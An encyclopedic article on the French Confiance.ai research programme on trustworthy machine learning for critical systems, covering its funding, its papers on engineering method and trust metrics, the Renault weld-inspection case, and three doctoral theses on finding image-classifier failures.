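# Scientific publications and doctoral theses of the French Confiance.ai programme

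## What Confiance.ai was and how its first papers presented it

Confiance.ai was a French research programme on how to build machine learning into products whose failure can injure people or cause a company heavy losses. It ran from January 2021 to September 2024 and was managed by IRT SystemX, a technology research institute at Paris-Saclay. Its researchers produced papers, doctoral theses and white papers. Much of this work was about engineering method: what to specify, what to measure, and what evidence to give a safety manager before a machine learning component goes into a car, an aircraft or a factory.

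The programme was part of a *Grand Défi* ("grand challenge"), the French state's term for a public investment programme in disruptive technology. This one concerned the security, reliability and certification of AI-based systems, and it had three pillars. According to PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges*, Confiance.ai covered design and industrialisation, the PRISSMA project covered evaluation, and a third pillar covered the standards needed for certification. Confiance.ai could therefore propose methods and tools, but the rules on how much evidence is enough were largely outside its scope.

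Nine companies founded the programme: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. Four research bodies joined them: the atomic energy commission CEA, the computer science institute Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry in Toulouse, and IRT SystemX. *Appel a manifestation d’interet* (2020), the organisers' December call to university laboratories, also lists the electricity company EDF as a partner, but *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), the press release for the official launch the following July, does not. In IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), the organisers reported nearly fifty partners by March 2024. The September end date comes from IRT Saint Exupéry's *Confiance.AI Project*.

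The launch release puts the budget of Confiance.ai at €45 million for 2021 to 2024, while the call to laboratories gives €30 million over four years for the whole Grand Défi, with companies and institutions adding their own contributions. In the launch release, the transport minister, Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, said that the state's investment programme was financing Confiance.ai with €30 million. This suggests that €45 million was the total and €30 million the public share, which would leave about €15 million for the partners. It does not fully reconcile the figures, however, because the call assigned the €30 million to all three pillars of the Grand Défi, not to Confiance.ai alone.

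### Why learned behaviour resists the usual checks

A critical system is one whose failure can kill people, make a mission fail or ruin a business. Automatic braking in a car is one example. A gas supplier's demand forecasting is another if a wrong forecast can leave hospitals without enough gas. The machine learning component is the part of such a system that engineers train on data. In automatic braking, it might be the neural network that finds pedestrians in the camera image, while ordinary software applies the brakes.

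The established way for engineers to check ordinary software is to write a requirement, derive a design from it, code the design, and test the code against the requirement. An auditor can then trace a requirement such as "brake when an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance" to the lines of code that implement it. Nobody can do this with a neural network, because no particular group of its learned parameters corresponds to the requirement "detect pedestrians".

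In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, a paper from the programme's first year, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why it is hard to make such systems trustworthy. The environment is often too complex to reduce to a clear set of possible inputs, and engineers supply examples of inputs and outputs instead of specifying the relation between them, as they once did. They suggest treating the training data as the detailed requirements. An auditor can inspect that data, but ten thousand labelled street photographs show the right answer only for those ten thousand cases. Mattioli and her colleagues acknowledge that a valid demonstration might need millions of test samples in the worst case, and in 2022 they judged formal verification and simulation to be at an early stage.

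In their account, the operational design domain (ODD) makes the problem tractable by stating the conditions under which a function should work properly. For a vehicle, these might be closed roads, certain kinds of weather, and the presence or absence of pedestrians and animals. The designer promises nothing outside the domain, and the data have to cover the conditions inside it.

Within the domain, engineers break "trustworthy" down into trustworthiness attributes. One of these is robustness, which is how little the model's output degrades when something disturbs its input. A key performance indicator (KPI) measures an attribute, for instance by the loss of accuracy when the camera image darkens by a fifth. Confidence calibration concerns the confidence that a classifier attaches to its answers. Of a thousand detections at 80% confidence, about 800 should be right. If only 600 are, a braking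 rule with an 80% threshold will rely too heavily on the camera.

Multi-criteria aggregation combines scores on separate attributes into one judgement. This helps in choosing between, for example, a pedestrian detector that is more robust and one that is easier to explain. The choice of aggregation rule matters, since a plain average would let excellent explanations make up for dangerous fragility.

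An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. To argue that a detector is safe on a test track in daylight, an engineer might show separately that the data cover daylight driving, that the detector remains accurate in glare, and that a monitor detects dusk. IRT Saint Exupéry's researchers favoured the method because trust in AI cannot yet rest on practices validated by long use and standards. They built it into Capella, a tool for model-based systems engineering (MBSE), in which designers describe a system with linked formal diagrams instead of text documents. If someone replaces the camera, the diagrams should show which functions depend on it and which safety arguments need to be reviewed.

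### The authors and the record they left

Bertrand Braunschweig was the programme's scientific coordinator. He had worked on simulation and AI in the oil industry, directed Inria's research centres in Rennes and Saclay, and coordinated the national AI research programme, according to SafeAI's *Confiance.ai* (2022), the web page of a workshop session on the programme. François Terrier directed AI research at CEA and had a background in model-based engineering and the formal analysis of software. Rodolphe Gelin, a roboticist by background, led Renault's work on trustworthy AI and chaired the programme's steering board in 2022.

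Juliette Mattioli, a senior AI expert at Thales with a doctorate in computer vision, led many of the papers on engineering and measurement and later chaired the steering committee. Her *Trustworthy AI engineering to design, deploy and maintain industrial AI-based systems* (2024) described the programme's approach as rethinking several kinds of engineering together, from data and algorithms to software, safety, cybersecurity and human cognition. Henri Sohier of IRT SystemX was one of her co-authors on the 2022 paper about engineering activities.

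The publications include workshop, conference and journal papers, theses, and white papers, and should not all carry the same weight. Nine of the theses were under way by October 2021. In the white papers, the programme's managers give their own account of it. The last white paper is *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), with Michel Morvan as director of publication.

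The Confiance.ai collection in HAL, the French national open archive, is the most convenient record of the programme's output. A deposit in HAL is not evidence of peer review, and the number of records is not the number of papers. *Confiance.ai Days 2022. Booklet of articles & posters* (2022), for example, has a single record but contains 52 articles and posters from a three-day meeting in Saclay. About a dozen of those came from outside the programme through a call for papers, so inclusion in the booklet does not establish that Confiance.ai funded the work.

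### "The wall of safety for AI"

Among the early papers that present the programme, *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022) states the general aims. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)*, edited by Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022). The workshop was part of the AAAI conference, and Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier chaired the special session in which they presented the paper. The paper is best read as a plan with some first results, written by the people responsible for carrying out the plan. *Engineering Dependable AI Systems* is more technical. It proposes a model-based framework with two sides, one for developing and operating a system and one for the trust that people may justifiably place in it.

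The paper opens with five "walls" that AI might crash into: trust, energy, safety, human interaction and "inhumanity". It argues that any one of them could halt progress and cause a third "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest like those it dates to the 1970s and 1990s. No such winter has followed, and little in the programme's plan depends on the forecast.

The walls are more useful as a guide to the programme's scope. Energy covers the electricity used to train large models, a problem the authors planned to approach through embedded systems, where memory and power are scarce. Interaction covers misunderstandings between people and machines, such as an ambiguous order that leads a weapon to target a friendly vehicle. Inhumanity refers to the common sense, causal reasoning and slow, deliberate thought that the authors believed machines lacked. They left that wall to long-term research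 outside the programme.

The part of the paper on the safety wall deals with security against cyberattacks, such as small changes to an input that make a network misread a stop sign, or poisoned examples slipped into its training data. The slides for the talk, *An engineering platform for trustworthy AI* (2021), list "security" where the paper lists "safety". In the paper, safety is more a standard for judging the other obstacles than one of the five itself. The paper treats an attack, a misunderstood instruction or a lack of memory as a problem because each can make a system unsafe.

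Braunschweig and his co-authors adopted the broad word "trust" for the programme, but wrote that in its first phases "trustworthy" could be read as "safe". They based this reading on a distinction between technological factors of trust (checking that a conclusion is correct, robustness, the handling of uncertainty) and sociological ones, such as reputation or a third-party label. They took all the technological factors to bear on safety and made them the core of the work. This gave engineers something to measure, but it left fairness, privacy and social responsibility outside the main effort of the first phases, although all three appear in the lists of trust objectives that the paper cites from the standards body ISO.

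The authors then sort more than 40 scientific and technical challenges into three categories:

- **Engineering systems with AI components.** This covers building and qualifying the components and fitting them into embedded hardware. One challenge is a component that monitors whether it is still inside its ODD. It needs a definition of the domain as formal as possible, an alert when the system nears the boundary, and a mechanism that stops it once it has crossed.
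- **Learning data.** Here the work is to judge whether data and knowledge are good enough to learn from, and to construct better data where they are not.
- **Human interaction.** Designers, certifiers and users need different explanations of the same system. The researchers had tried a dozen explanation methods and tools by early 2022 and found none that fully solved the problem.

They planned to start with neural networks in applications of low criticality, for example those with a person still in the loop. By the end of the programme, they wanted to reach hybrid systems, which combine learning with explicit knowledge, and the whole range of critical systems. This plan proved optimistic, and in March 2024, the programme's final year, IRT SystemX listed hybrid AI and the cybersecurity of critical AI systems among the subjects for new projects.

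The programme planned to validate its work on industrial use cases. It started with six, according to *“Confiance.ai” programme* (2021), including road scenes, aerial photographs, welding inspection and collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft. A company that offered a case had to bring a function built with AI, an authority's objection to that function, the data or knowledge behind it, and the person responsible for the product. It also had to disclose how its engineers had developed and tested the function.

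Few companies can be that open. For bought-in components such as smart cameras, the authors expected to produce questions for the supplier more than technical tools. For confidential cases, partners would try the methods privately. The authors thought these trials might be even more useful than the shared ones, because nobody had designed the tools around those cases. That may be true for the partners, but outside readers cannot check successes that stay inside a company.

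### The Renault welding example

Renault had trained a neural network to judge from photographs whether a weld on a vehicle chassis was good, to help the human operator who inspects the welds. Chassis welds affect the car's safety. According to the paper, the classifier performed very well, but the factory's quality managers still did not trust it, so the goal was to assemble arguments that would change their minds. The example is telling in a paper that interprets trust as safety, because the managers' judgement was the obstacle to using the system.

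The researchers first tested robustness by altering weld photographs to simulate problems a camera can have on a production line: changes in lighting, blur from motion or loss of focus, dead pixels and dead columns. They increased the strength of each disturbance and plotted how the classifier's errors grew. A curve that stays flat and then climbs steeply shows roughly where the network stops being reliable.

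Braunschweig and colleagues left three questions about such a curve to be settled with the owner of the use case: which kinds of noise are relevant, what amplitude is realistic, and how the result relates to the factory's quality requirement. They did not present the curve as proof of anything. The last question is the hardest. Suppose the requirement limits the share of faulty welds that the classifier misses. Write *m(s)* for the chance of missing a faulty weld at disturbance strength *s*, and *p(s)* for how often that strength occurs when faulty welds pass the camera. The share missed is then the sum of *p(s)* × *m(s)* over all strengths. Laboratory tests can estimate *m(s)*, but *p(s)* has to come from the factory. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for *m(s)*, because if one weld in a hundred is faulty, a classifier that passes every weld is 99% accurate but misses every faulty one.

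The researchers also made explanation maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most influenced the classifier's decision. They tried several published methods, including Occlusion, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how much the classifier's score changes. The maps showed that the classifier relied particularly on one part of the weld.

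The paper identifies three audiences for such a map. A developer can use it to check the model, an inspector on the line can consult it, and a quality manager may conclude from it that the system deserves trust because it relies on the right part of the image. A map is useful for exposing a network that has learned to rely on the background or a mark on the fixture. But a network can use exactly the right part of a weld image and still misclassify the weld, so the manager also needs error rates.

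Work on the case continued for the rest of the programme. In its 2024 announcement, IRT SystemX described this work as the first end-to-end evaluation of the programme's method, with tools for robustness, explainability and monitoring, and called those tools perfectly applicable. IRT SystemX gave no error rates in the announcement and did not say whether the quality managers accepted the system.

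## How the papers propose to engineer and measure trustworthy machine learning

In the Renault case, the hard part was connecting the factory's quality requirement to the researchers' error curve. Much of the programme's work on method concerns that connection. The researchers described the steps from a requirement to a deployed model and linked them to a safety argument. They also looked for metrics for properties such as robustness, and for a way to combine those metrics.

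### From requirement to deployed model

In their 2022 paper on engineering activities, Mattioli and colleagues divide the work into six stages: problem specification, data engineering, algorithm design, implementation, evaluation and deployment. These stages could apply, for example, to developing a pedestrian detector for automatic braking.

Engineers first specify what the whole car must do, treating it as a black box. For example, they might require it to brake for pedestrians in town by day and by night. From this they derive data requirements, which state what the training and test images must contain, and model requirements, which state how well the detector must perform. The model requirements should give figures with tolerances where possible, define what a valid output looks like, and specify the expected response to disturbances and attacks. Each car-level requirement that applies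 to the detector needs at least one data or model requirement to cover it. If the engineers add requirements of their own, they record the reasons and tell the people who assess the safety of the whole car.

In data engineering, the ODD becomes a data set specification. Engineers translate the operating conditions into attributes that describe each image, such as light, weather and distance to the pedestrian. They also account for variety within the pedestrian class, which includes children and people in wheelchairs. They then specify which attributes are mandatory, how to verify them, and which combinations the images must cover, including rare ones.

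Six attributes with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A hundred test images of each would come to more than 1.5 million, which is how a test set can reach the paper's worst case of millions of samples. A narrower ODD reduces the number of images needed, since a car that never drives at night needs no night images.

The team splits the finished data into a training set, from which the model learns its parameters, a validation set for choosing settings such as the number of layers, and a test set for the final assessment. The sets are kept separate because a model tuned on its own test data will look better than it is. With little data, the validation and test sets may be too small to be informative, so the paper suggests k-fold validation, in which the team divides the data into *k* equal parts and tests on each part in turn.

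Algorithm design uses the requirements and the data to produce a trained model. Implementation fits that model to the target hardware, which can change its timing and power consumption. Evaluation compares the model's behaviour with the requirements, and the team may have to return to training if the model falls short. The cause can be hard to find because it may lie in the data, the training program or the underlying software framework. Deployment puts the model into the car, where engineers have to monitor, maintain and adapt it as conditions change.

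Mattioli and her colleagues do not describe implementation and deployment in detail, because both depend heavily on the hardware. This is a considerable gap for critical systems. As they point out, a check on the model before implementation is useful only if engineers can show that its result still holds afterwards.

They also criticise the usual practice of testing a model on a held-out part of the data, because this test has few links to the operating constraints in the specification. They want quality control at every stage, with the results passed on to later stages. For example, if the data engineers know that they have few images of rain, the people who evaluate the detector should know it too.

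For certification, the paper draws on the Overarching Properties, an initiative the US Federal Aviation Administration started in 2016. Under these, a product should have the right intended functions, implement them correctly, and contain nothing beyond them that has an unacceptable effect on safety. Mattioli and her colleagues consider these properties too abstract to apply without refinement. The last is especially hard to apply to a neural network, because its parameters do not map onto separate functions. However, the researchers note that a model could remain a black box under this approach if the safety assessment places no requirement on it.

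### Modelling the work and the argument

*Justifying trust in AI/ML system using Engineering Models and Assurance Cases* (Adeljouma, Chenevier and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides for the programme's session at SafeAI 2022, shows how an engineering model and an argument can each provide input to the other. The model and the argument correspond to the two sides of the framework in *Engineering Dependable AI Systems*.

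An engineer first models each activity and the items it uses and produces, then writes down the properties those items should have and the ways the activity can fail. When people label street images, for example, the labels should be correct, but an annotator may overlook pedestrians in the dark. "The labels are correct" becomes a goal in the assurance case. A strategy breaks this goal into smaller ones until a test, a proof or a review can support each. These checks are also engineering work, so the engineer adds them to the workflow. Several strategies may serve the same goal, and the planned tool was to show the limitations of each.

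In 2022, automating these checks was still future work. *Assurance Cases to face the complexity of ML-based systems verification* (Mussot, Jenn and colleagues, 2024) presented tools that automatically produce verification and validation plans for specific properties. The software company Obeo, which built the assurance-case functions into Capella, describes the paper as IRT SystemX's approach in *Modeling Verification & Validation requirements in Capella using Assurance Cases*. The tools save planning work, but engineers still have to carry out the checks and judge the results.

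Doubts about the evidence in an assurance case also weaken its conclusion. Suppose a safety claim needs three independent pieces of evidence, each with a 90% chance of being sound. The chance that all three are sound is 0.9³, or about 73%, even if the diagram looks complete. A related paper by several of the same researchers, *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning* (Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues, 2024), addresses this subject, with the robustness of models as its use case.

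In the 2024 conference paper *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*, Awadid, Robert and Langlois set out to model the whole engineering cycle. They found no detailed step-by-step guide to building a critical system with machine learning. One reason they give is that systems engineers and machine learning engineers come from different cultures that are weakly connected.

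Awadid and her co-authors use Arcadia, the method behind Capella, to diagram the programme's workbench, a set of software tools, and the engineering work it has to support. Arcadia's four levels here run from the engineers' activities, through the functions and abstract resources of the workbench, to the actual tools. The paper mainly covers the activities. Its overall structure comes from draft standards for AI engineering. For the details, the team studied the programme's documents and interviewed its researchers, and they included only methods that seemed mature enough.

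The evaluation of robustness illustrates the approach. The top diagram shows the whole engineering cycle. From the step "evaluate the trained model", an engineer can open a process for robustness, then open its first phase to see the individual activities and their tools. In this phase, the engineer runs the model on perturbed data and measures how far its behaviour departs from normal. In the next phase, formal verification, a tool analyses the network's internals to prove mathematically that it has a stated property. Because proofs are resource-intensive, the programme recommends them only for models that have already done well in testing.

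That order is sensible because a single bad test result can rule a model out, but good results never prove it robust. If *n* independent trials under realistic conditions produce no failure, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so a limit of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A proof can cover every input within a stated range, but it establishes only the specified property.

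Engineers also need to find the standards and methods that apply to each step. In *Leveraging Knowledge Graph to design the Machine-Learning Engineering Body-of-Knowledge*, Mattioli, Tachet and colleagues (2024) proposed extracting concepts, standards and good practices from documents and combining them in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that engineers can query.

### Attributes and their indicators

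Mattioli and her colleagues (2022) wrote that a critical system with machine learning must demonstrate validity, security, explainability and responsibility. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle* (Mattioli, Besson and colleagues, 2026) kept nearly the same list. These broad properties need to be broken down into more specific attributes, with KPIs to measure them.

*An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, *AI and Ethics*, 2024) covers both. It starts from surveys of quality measures for AI systems and from what users expect, including that a system will not act without informing them. Five of its eight authors also contributed to *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, 2024), a literature review that sorts the attributes into six groups called macro-attributes.

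| Macro-attribute | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Whether the data are fit to learn from | Completeness: the share of items that are not missing |
| Operability | How well the system works in production | Recall: the share of actual pedestrians that the detector finds |
| Dependability | Whether the service deserves justified trust | Availability: uptime divided by uptime plus downtime |
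| Robustness | Whether performance survives disturbed or unusual inputs | Performance on deliberately corrupted data |
| Explainability | Whether people can understand the system's behaviour | Fidelity: how closely an explanation matches the model near a given input |
| Human control | Whether people keep oversight and their rights | Requirements, such as privacy rules, without a formula |

According to the review, engineers can assess these attributes only if the ODD is clear, but many developers of AI prototypes either never describe the ODD or define it as whatever their training data cover. Under that definition, a test of whether the data cover the ODD is circular and cannot find any gaps.

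Some of the indicators depend on expert judgement even though they are expressed as formulas. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023), a SafeAI workshop paper, scores the timeliness of data as (1 − age / shelf life)ˢ while the data are within their shelf life. Experts choose both the shelf life and the exponent *s*. Six-month-old data with a shelf life of two years score 0.75 if *s* is 1 and about 0.56 if *s* is 2.

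The paper scores the correctness of a value as 1 / (1 + *d*), where *d* is its distance from the true value. This score depends on the unit of measurement. A label that puts a pedestrian one metre from the true position scores 0.5 if distance is measured in metres and about 0.01 if it is measured in centimetres. Two companies could therefore report very different figures for the same data unless they agree on a unit.

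The 2023 paper also makes an error that matters for safety when it states that a precision close to 1 means the model missed no true positives. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, as Awadid and her colleagues define it in their review. A detector that raises one correct alarm and misses ninety-nine pedestrians has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01. Recall matters more for emergency braking, although false alarms can also cause accidents.

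Their definition of local robustness counts a model *M* as robust at an input *x* if *M(x′)* = *M(x)* for every disturbed input *x′* within a distance δ of *x*. A detector that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image meets this definition. Mattioli and her co-authors had written in 2022 that an inaccurate system cannot be robust, but the later formula omits that condition. Engineers therefore have to consider error rates alongside a robustness score. They also have to choose δ to match the disturbances that the camera will meet in use.

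### From many scores to one

In the 2023 paper, Mattioli and colleagues propose an overall trustworthiness score for engineers who may want a single verdict when choosing between two detectors. They concede that trustworthiness cannot be "measured" in the strict sense because, unlike length, it has no physical reference quantity. The score is instead meant to represent the preferences of stakeholders, such as safety engineers, auditors and users.

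The method has four steps. The team arranges the attributes in a tree, chooses a KPI or another form of assessment for each attribute at the ends of the branches, converts the results to a common scale from 0 to 1, and combines them. The authors write the last two steps as

*u(x)* = *F*(*u₁(x₁)*, …, *uₙ(xₙ)*)

Here *xᵢ* is the raw result for attribute *i*, and the function *uᵢ* converts it into a degree of satisfaction, from 0 for the total absence of the property to 1 for complete satisfaction. The same miss rate of 2% might score 0.9 in a parking aid and 0.1 in an emergency brake. The recommended method for constructing these functions is MACBETH, in which people judge how much more attractive one level of performance is than another.

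The function *F* combines the satisfaction scores. It must return 0 when every score is 0 and 1 when every score is 1, and it must never decrease when a score rises. Taking the plain average or the lowest score would meet these conditions, but the choice between them can change which system ranks first.

In an invented example, detector A scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for explainability and 0.3 for robustness, while detector B scores 0.7 for all three.

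| Rule for combining the scores | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The average does not show that A is fragile, and changing the weights reverses the ranking. Mattioli and her colleagues consider the weighted sum too limited for a different reason: it assumes that the criteria do not interact. They point instead to the Choquet integral, which gives weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones.

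In the example, A scores 0.3 on robustness and 0.6 higher on both accuracy and explainability. Its Choquet score is therefore 0.3 + 0.6*w*, where *w* is the weight of accuracy and explainability as a pair, and all three attributes together weigh 1. If *w* is two thirds, A scores 0.7, the same as its plain average. If the stakeholders decide that the pair is worth little without robustness and set *w* at 0.2, A scores 0.42. B scores 0.7 whatever the value of *w*.

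The Choquet integral can thus penalise a dangerous weakness, but only if someone has chosen weights that do so. It also needs many weights. Three attributes require six, one for each attribute and each pair, and the review's six macro-attributes would require 62. Analysts often consider only interactions between pairs, which reduces the 62 to 20. That is still a lot for a safety manager to set, and they may find it hard to judge what explainability and data quality are worth together.

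The paper leaves the weights to the stakeholders' preferences. It accepts that trustworthiness depends partly on individual interpretation and calls for rigorous procedures to manage this subjectivity, but it does not say whose preferences prevail when a production manager and a safety engineer disagree. In an industrial project, this may be the most contentious decision in the method, though a formula can make it look technical.

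The way attributes are grouped in the tree can also affect the result. *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms*, a 2022 poster by Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues, groups them by engineering discipline. The 2023 paper groups them under technology, interaction, ethics and trust intermediaries such as certifiers, and acknowledges that the placement of notions like explainability, which belong to more than one group, was arbitrary. If a team gives equal weight to four branches and then to the attributes within each branch, an attribute in a branch of two carries an eighth of the total weight, while one in a branch of five carries a twentieth. Moving explainability to another branch could therefore change the verdict on a detector even if the detector stayed the same.

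Mattioli and her colleagues also suggest radar charts, which display all the scores side by side, though they note that the charts do not show how attributes depend on one another. A radar chart would still show A's low robustness. The 2022 pipeline offers firmer protection because its model requirements come with tolerances. Engineers can reject every model that fails to meet one of them and use the combined score only to choose among the rest. With a minimum of 0.5 for robustness, A would be rejected regardless of the weights.

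The 2023 paper describes the aggregation step as work in progress. The 2024 review repeats the four steps but does not apply them to the scores of a real system.

### Whether the method reduces failures

None of these papers shows that engineers who follow the method build systems that fail less often. The 2022 paper on engineering activities reviews the process and states that trustworthy components still needed much research and practice. The 2023 paper explains its indicators but does not test whether systems with higher scores cause fewer accidents or production faults.

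In the 2024 paper on MBSE, Awadid and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested each method in their model separately on a use case, but had not yet tried a succession of methods on the same case. The model also did not cover every engineering step. IRT SystemX's March 2024 announcement about the Renault welds did not provide the missing evidence.

A convincing test would compare two teams given the same requirement, data and budget, with only one using the programme's method. An independent group would then count the pedestrians or faulty welds that each system missed. The test would need repeating with more pairs of teams across several products, because one team might simply have better engineers. This would be expensive, and for rare accidents it might take years to collect enough failures. Companies could start more cheaply by recording which faults the method's extra checks caught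 before release and how many of those their existing procedures had missed.

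## The doctoral theses and what they found

Engineers and researchers at the partner companies and institutes wrote most of the programme's papers on method. Confiance.ai funded doctoral theses at university laboratories for problems that still needed basic research.

### How the programme commissioned research

The call to laboratories, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt*, opened on 10 December 2020. Laboratories had until 25 January 2021 to reply, in no more than three pages. They could propose a one-off study, such as a review of the state of the art, or a project to bring existing research closer to application, usually through a postdoc. They could also propose a thesis or postdoc on an open problem, or an arrangement of their own.

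For a one-off study, the programme would pay either the laboratory's marginal costs or half of the full cost, depending on the type of laboratory. IRT SystemX would employ doctoral students and postdocs itself and pay the laboratories for their supervisors' time. The call reserved up to 20% of the programme's budget for academic contributions, which would be €9 million on a budget of €45 million.

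A committee of partner representatives, led by the scientific coordinator, assessed each proposal's team, scientific interest, relevance and cost. The selected laboratories were to meet the industrial partners in workshops in early 2021 to settle the thesis subjects, so that students could start that autumn. The companies therefore had a say in both the choice of laboratories and the research questions.

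By October 2021, the programme had selected 11 laboratories and included 9 theses and 4 postdocs, according to ActuIA's *The Confiance.ai program reveals its first significant results* (2021). The laboratories included LIP6 at Sorbonne University, the Toulouse mathematics institute and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre.

Public records connect at least three completed theses to the programme. ONERA's *Thèses de doctorat, HDR et post-docs* (2024) lists Confiance.ai as a funder of Pol Labarbarie's thesis. The Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France's defence notice, *Thèse de Houssem Ouertatani* (2024), places Ouertatani's work within the programme. ONERA lists only IRT SystemX as the funder of Adrien Le Coz's thesis, but HAL's Confiance.ai collection includes a paper from it, *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*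 (2024), which Le Coz wrote with Ouertatani and other colleagues.

| Author | University and defence date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Houssem Ouertatani | Lille, 6 December 2024 | Automatic design of small, fast vision networks |
| Pol Labarbarie | Paris-Saclay, 18 December 2024 | Whether printed patches can fool vision systems in the real world |
| Adrien Le Coz | Paris-Saclay, 19 December 2024 | The conditions under which an image classifier is reliable |

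All three theses concern computer vision, and Stéphane Herbin of ONERA directed two of them. The three are a narrow sample of the programme, whose call also covered knowledge-based AI and human interaction.

### Le Coz: searching for a classifier's limits

Le Coz's thesis, "Characterization of a Reliability Domain for Image Classifiers", examines a classifier's reliability domain, meaning the conditions under which it can be trusted. Engineers specify the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to work, before they train a model, but they have to discover the reliability domain by studying the trained model. For example, a pedestrian detector's ODD may include fog even though the detector fails in fog.

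On his website, Le Coz divides the work into three parts. He generated extreme images to show where a classifier fails, studied how well its confidence predicts its errors, and used models that link text and images to describe in words the conditions under which it fails.

The first paper, *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024), dates from a July 2022 workshop. It uses StyleGAN2, a network that generates images from a list of numbers. Each list is a point in the network's latent space, and changing one number tends to change one visible feature, such as the thickness of a stroke.

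The researchers used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and blurred half of the images and added noise to them. A simple classifier trained on this mixture reached 97% accuracy on the test images. That figure doesn't show which digits the classifier got wrong, so the researchers looked for the latent numbers that most affected its answers.

StyleGAN2 produces each image from a list of numbers. For each number, the researchers calculated the rate at which the classifier's score for the correct digit changes as that number changes. They averaged this rate over many images and ranked the numbers by the average. Then they started from an average digit and shifted one influential number until the score for the correct digit fell to 0.5. They called the resulting image a corner case.

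Of the ten most influential numbers, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. The usual test filters can add noise or blur but cannot deform a digit, so the method can reveal weaknesses that those filters miss. The researchers also compared two classifiers on images increasingly far from the well-classified ones, and the classifier trained only on clean digits lost accuracy faster.

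Some corner cases are hard to interpret. When the researchers altered an image of a 3, it tended to turn into an 8, a 1 or a 5. If the altered image really shows an 8, a classifier is right to stop labelling it a 3. Someone therefore has to look at the images before counting these cases as failures.

### Choosing which images to generate

By 2024, researchers could use text-to-image models to specify test conditions in words. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal had already used one to find classifier failures in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022). For example, a flower in the picture made one classifier more likely to mistake a fly for a bee. The drawback was the computing needed to generate so many images.

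To reduce the number of tests needed, Le Coz and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, a search method for tests that take a lot of time or computation. It fits a fast predictive model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions to choose the next test.

The researchers' classifier had to decide whether a picture showed a dog. It was more than 99% accurate on the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They described new pictures by weather, location, time of day, colour of the dog and viewpoint. This gave 1,344 combinations (4 × 7 × 2 × 8 × 3), of which 1,032 remained after they removed impossible ones such as sunshine at night.

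Each round of the search had three steps:

1. The generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, produced images from a sentence describing one combination. A second model discarded images that did not match the sentence.
2. The classifier labelled the remaining images, and the researchers recorded its accuracy.
3. A statistical model estimated the accuracy of the untested combinations and selected the next one.

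To judge the search, the researchers first tested every combination with 50 images, which took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. The classifier scored 98% on white dogs seen from the side on a beach by day when it was sunny, and 86% when it was raining. It scored 66% on blue dogs seen from behind in the mountains on a foggy night.

The search found all 103 of the worst combinations, the lowest tenth, after testing about 40% of the 1,032, though a caption in the same paper gives about 300 combinations, or 29%. Testing 40% would take about 80 hours, instead of 200 for all of them. A random search would on average have to test more than 1,020 combinations to find all 103. Combinatorial testing, a standard software method that an earlier study had recommended for this task, did little better than random selection.

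These savings depend on failures following a pattern. The researchers' predictive model adds up a separate effect for each attribute. It can learn that night and rear views are both difficult and predict that a rear view at night is worse. But if snow and beaches are each harmless and the classifier fails only on snowy beaches, the search is unlikely to test that combination early. The researchers acknowledge that an incomplete search may miss a combination that is difficult for an unusual reason.

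The individual accuracies are also imprecise. With 50 images, the difference between 98% and 94% is two images, and a measured accuracy of 86% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Some of the 103 combinations may therefore rank among the "worst" by chance. The researchers suggested making rough estimates with 20 images and then testing the suspicious combinations with 200.

### Whether the failures carry over to real photographs

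Neither paper tested whether the classifiers fail on real images under the same conditions. In the MNIST paper, Le Coz and colleagues said they had demonstrated their approach only on generated images. To apply the approach to a real photograph, they would first need to find the point in the latent space that reproduces that photograph.

A classifier may fail to recognise a dog in a generated image for at least three reasons. It may have a real weakness with dogs at night, the image may not show a recognisable dog, or the generator may leave traces that no camera produces. All three lower the measured accuracy, but only the first matters for a deployed system.

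In the dog experiment, nearly all the images of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night came out as cartoons, but the cartoon style disappeared when the researchers replaced rain with snow. A drop in accuracy in the rain could therefore come from the drawing style rather than the rain itself. The generator also added umbrellas in the rain and sunglasses at the beach, so the classifier's score for "rain" partly reflects how well it handles images with umbrellas.

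The filter helps remove pictures that do not match the sentence, but the remaining pictures may still not look like photographs. Some of the conditions are also unlikely to matter. About a quarter of the combinations involve a green or blue dog, and a low score on those is of little use for estimating how often the classifier would fail in practice.

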